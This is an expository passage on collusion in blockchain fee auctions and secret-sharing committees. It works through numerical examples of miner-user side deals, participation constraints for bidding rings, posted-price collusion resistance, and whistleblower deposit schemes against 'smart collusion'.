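If Ben and his partner don't know Ana's bid, they can still gain on average. Suppose they know only that her value is uniformly distributed between $0 and $20. Honest bidding is worth $8 to them together, whatever her value. They do best if Ben bids $14, which is worth $9.80 on average. If they could see her bid, they would expect $11.60. Hiding the bids therefore halves their gain over honest bidding, from $3.60 to $1.80. They still gain because bidding too high leaves them no worse off together than honest bidding. If Ben outbids Ana by mistake, his payment goes to his partner, and the two of them still have a slot worth $8 to him.

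But overbidding may cost a user money later. On Bitcoin, users can't withdraw a transaction after sending it to the network. If Ben bids $9.99 and loses, a later block may confirm his transaction and charge him up to $9.99 for something worth $8 to him. He could lose as much as $1.99, which equals the whole gain from the collusion. Chung and Shi show that some mechanisms can resist collusion once the model includes this cost. If the cost is smaller than in the worst case, or the miner can collude with more users, their mechanism has to confirm fewer transactions. For example, if the cost is half the worst case and the miner can collude with two users, the mechanism picks eight high bids and confirms only two of them, at random.

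### The colluders' own participation constraint

Ben won't bid $14 unless the miner promises him at least $2 if he wins by mistake. Colluding is a scheme that people can decline to join, so it has a participation constraint of its own. For every member,

u(collude) + side payment received ≥ u(honest).

Each member's outside option is now what they would earn by playing honestly. That is $0 for Ben, because he would lose an honest auction, and $8 for the miner.

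Bidders can also have an outside option above zero. If Ben agrees not to bid, Ana wins the slot for nothing and can pay him part of the $8 she saves. If she pays him $5, both are better off. If he asks for $9, she refuses, because the $1 she would have left is more than zero but less than the $2 she would earn if both bid honestly. This assumes that Ben would bid honestly after a refusal. If he knew her value and could commit to bidding $9.99, her outside option would fall to one cent, much as the weapon seller's threat lowered the value of refusing.

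When colluders know one another's values and can pay each other freely, side payments can make every member better off under any plan that raises their total utility. The participation constraint then adds no further restriction, so cryptographers can add up a coalition's utilities. When values are private, members may lie to get a larger side payment. As in bilateral trade, members then need a reason both to be honest and to join, and it may be impossible to provide both under a plan that raises the total.

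Economists first studied this problem in ordinary auctions. In 1992, Preston McAfee and John McMillan found that a bidding ring whose members can't pay one another can do no better than to have every member submit the same bid. If members can pay one another and keep newcomers out, they in effect hold their own auction before the real one.

Suppose two bidders have values uniform on [0, 1] and the seller has set no reserve price. They hold a private auction in which the winner gets the object from the seller for nothing and pays the loser half of the winning bid, as in the auction for equal partners. Each does best to bid two-thirds of their value, and a member with value v expects

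v²/2 + 1/6.

If the members bid honestly against each other, a member with value v would expect a payoff of v²/2. The ring gives every member 1/6 more than that, whatever their value, so it meets its participation constraint. The seller loses the 1/3 he would have earned on average. A bidder with a value of 1 would turn down a ring that offered her only 0.4, because she expects 0.5 without it.

In 1997, Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort made the side contract a mechanism design problem in its own right. In their model, an organiser who doesn't know the members' types proposes the contract. The contract must give members a reason to report their types honestly, balance its payments, and leave each member at least as well off as they would expect to be without it. Yeon-Koo Che and Jinwoo Kim showed in 2006 that a designer can exploit these limits so that, in a large class of settings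 with risk-neutral participants, collusion doesn't reduce the designer's payoff. In 2009 they allowed bidders to collude about whether to take part as well as about their bids, and found that a seller can often still earn as much as without collusion.

### Counting only workable collusion

Ferreira, Gafni and Resnick (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Collusion-resistance via Posted Prices*, apply similar limits to the sale of block space. They count a collusion as a threat only if each member does best by being honest with the other colluders and expects to earn at least as much as by playing honestly in the original auction. The first condition also applies to the miner, who might add fake bids to get more money from his partners. Members apply the second condition before they know their values, which lets more collusions qualify than an interim test, where each member knows his own value.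 A mechanism that resists all these collusions therefore also resists those that qualify under the interim test.

Suppose the protocol sells a slot for $10 and the only user values it at $5. The miner could let her buy it and secretly refund $6. He would keep $4 and she would gain $1, whereas without the deal there would be no sale. But a user who values the slot at $20 could pretend to value it at $5 and get the same refund. She would gain $16 instead of $10, and the miner would earn $4 instead of $10.

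The miner can remove the reason to lie by refunding $5 to everyone whose value is at least $5. This amounts to cutting the price from $10 to $5. Users like the change, but whether the miner does depends on their values:

| User's value is uniform between | Miner's average income at $10 | Miner's average income at $5 | Does the miner join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 and $20 | $5.00 | $3.75 | No |
| $0 and $12 | $1.67 | $2.92 | Yes |

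In the first case, the miner earns the most at $10, so he has no reason to lower the price. In the second, he earns the most at $6, and both sides gain if the price falls from $10 towards $6.

Ferreira and colleagues prove that this holds more generally. Consider a protocol that charges a single user a fixed price and burns a fixed part b of it. If values follow a distribution for which Myerson's rule needs no smoothing, the price resists workable collusion exactly when

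b ≤ price ≤ the price that maximises the miner's income, given b.

For values uniform on [0, 1], the upper limit on the price is (1 + b)/2. With no burning (b = 0), any price up to 1/2 is safe, and the miner can earn up to 1/4 on average. Under the usual standard, the protocol would have to burn the whole price, and the miner would earn nothing.

Ferreira and colleagues show that without the colluders' participation constraint, when colluders are required only to be honest with one another, the protocol must still burn the whole price. Suppose the price is 1/2 and the protocol burns nothing. The miner could refund everyone in full, which would give users no reason to lie to him and raise the average total gain from 3/8 to 1/2. But he would refuse, because his own income would fall from 1/4 to zero.

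The user could offer the miner 0.3 in advance, before learning her own value. The miner would expect to earn 0.3 instead of 0.25, and the user would expect to gain 0.2 instead of 0.125. The definition excludes this deal because it also requires that no colluding user lose money in any outcome, and a user whose value turned out to be 0.1 would lose 0.2. The result therefore depends on users being unable or unwilling to commit before they know their values.

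For other distributions, some prices below the upper limit can also be unsafe. In one of the paper's examples, values range from 0 to about 1.2 and the miner's income has two peaks, at prices of about 0.38 and 0.85. If the price is 0.5, both sides would gain by lowering it to 0.38.

The theorem covers one user and one slot, and it assumes that the protocol confirms nobody if more than one user bids. It therefore doesn't show whether the weaker standard allows a good mechanism for a congested block, where the impossibility results cause the most trouble.

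### How much should colluders trust each other?

Ferreira and colleagues argue that the usual standard assumes complete trust among colluders. They quote Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg, who observe that earlier definitions "mostly seem to capture collusion between trusted entities". Gafni (2025), in *A Small Collusion is All You Need*, notes doubt about whether users and miners have time to agree on a plan and carry it out on Ethereum, where a new block appears every 12 seconds.

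Some coalitions, however, need no trust. A miner with his own transactions to record knows what they are worth to him, and Ferreira and colleagues accept that the usual standard fits this case better. That standard also covers one person who bids under several names. Colluders who don't trust each other can use a smart contract to enforce the side payments, and Chung and Shi note that users can easily find the large miners. Gafni adds that anonymous bidders may worry less about prosecution than members of an ordinary cartel do.

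Coalitions don't have to be large either. Gafni proves that if a mechanism resists the miner colluding with any two users, it resists him colluding with any number, under a mild assumption about how it breaks ties. Resisting collusion with one user is not enough. Chung and colleagues describe an auction in which the price falls by half when more than ten transactions go through. Suppose it falls from $2 to $1, the protocol burns all payments, and ten users value their transactions at $3 each. Adding a fake eleventh bid costs $1. A single colluding user would save $1, which only covers that cost, but two would save $2 and share a profit of $1.

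The usual standard is the safer test, because any mechanism that passes it also resists every collusion that Ferreira and colleagues count. But when block space is limited, no useful mechanism can pass it and also keep users honest. Designers can instead try to limit what colluders can know or do. *What Can Cryptography Do For Decentralized Mechanism Design* has the miners run the auction as a joint computation, so that a coalition must commit to its bids before it sees anyone else's and can't ignore the selection rule. Under these limits, useful mechanisms exist for limited blocks if the miners collude with only one user, but not if they collude with two or more. The miners still can't earn anything from fees.

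### Rewarding traitors

Designers can also discourage participants from joining a collusion by paying its members to expose it. This is useful for committees that hold shares of a secret. In an example from *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, several servers hold shares of a user's signing key and can combine them to approve payments she never authorised. Dziembowski, Faust, Lizurej and colleagues designed a form of secret sharing in which a colluder can prove that the secret was illegally reconstructed.

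Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Omertà*, study when colluders would use such a proof. Suppose all five members of a committee have to collude, and each would earn $100 by doing so and nothing extra by being honest. The protocol takes a $101 deposit from each. If exactly one of them blows the whistle, it keeps all five deposits and pays that person a reward of $104. If more than one does, it keeps the deposits and pays no reward. The payoffs after a collusion are:

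| | Ana | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody blows the whistle | $100 | $100 |
| Only Ana blows the whistle | 100 + 104 − 101 = $103 | 100 − 101 = −$1 |

If everyone else stays silent, Ana gains $3 by reporting the collusion, so everyone staying silent is not an equilibrium. If someone does report it, at least one other member loses money and would have done better to stay honest. The collusion fails because it violates that member's participation constraint.

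The colluders can respond with their own smart contract, which takes $4 from each of them and burns the money if anyone blows the whistle. Ana would then get $99 by betraying the others and $100 by staying silent, so everyone has a reason to join. Kelkar and colleagues call this smart collusion. They prove that no whistleblowing scheme can prevent it completely, because a large enough fine always keeps colluders silent. This holds even if whistleblowers are anonymous and the protocol can identify every colluder.

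The protocol can still make the colluders' contract expensive. Suppose it raises the deposit it requires to $151 and pays $754, almost all it collects, to a single whistleblower. To keep Ana silent, the colluders would have to threaten her with a $603 fine. It would be cheaper to let her blow the whistle and make her share the reward. Each of the other four would otherwise lose $51 overall, so Ana would have to pay them $204 in total, and the colluders would need a deposit of that size to make her do so.

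For larger committees, let t be the number of members who must collude and V what each of them would earn. If the protocol takes a deposit of slightly more than V + γ from each member, where γ is an extra amount that it chooses, the colluders need a deposit of more than

(t − 1) × γ.

In the example, γ is $50 and the formula gives $200. If 1,000 members have to collude, adding $1,000 to each protocol deposit forces the colluders to post deposits of about $1 million. The colluders' deposit is roughly t times the protocol's when γ is large compared with V. With a small committee or a small γ, the advantage is much smaller.

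These results cover only equilibria in which nobody randomises, which is an important limit. Suppose the five members agree to let a public lottery choose the whistleblower after they have colluded. Each then has a one in five chance of the $754 reward and expects

100 + 754/5 − 151 = $99.80

from joining, without any contract to punish traitors. The protocol could make this unprofitable by paying the whistleblower only $200 and burning the other $555, since each member would then expect to lose $11. But Ana would then gain only $49 by betraying the others, and a fine of about $50 would keep her silent.

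The deposits also have to be acceptable to honest members. When only some of the committee must collude, the scheme can take every member's deposit, including those of members who stayed honest. This never happens if the threat works, but a coalition willing to lose money could cost an honest member $151, so the scheme isn't weakly immune. If the proof identifies the colluders, the protocol could take only their deposits.

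The designer must also estimate what collusion is worth. If it turned out to be worth $200 to each member, a deposit of $151 would deter nobody, because a colluder who lost the whole deposit would still be $49 ahead. Kelkar and colleagues think designers can estimate this for services that hold customers' money, but that doing so is harder for a service that supplies random numbers to other applications.

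Some collusions also need a customer, such as someone who pays the servers to sign a document without recording it. The customer can blow the whistle at any time, and the servers can leave their deposits with the protocol for as long as they stay in business. To keep the customer silent, the servers would have to hold the customer's deposit forever. For someone who wanted only one signature, that is the same as losing the deposit. A customer who values the secret service at less than the deposit would therefore refuse to take part. This protection works only if whistleblowers are anonymous.
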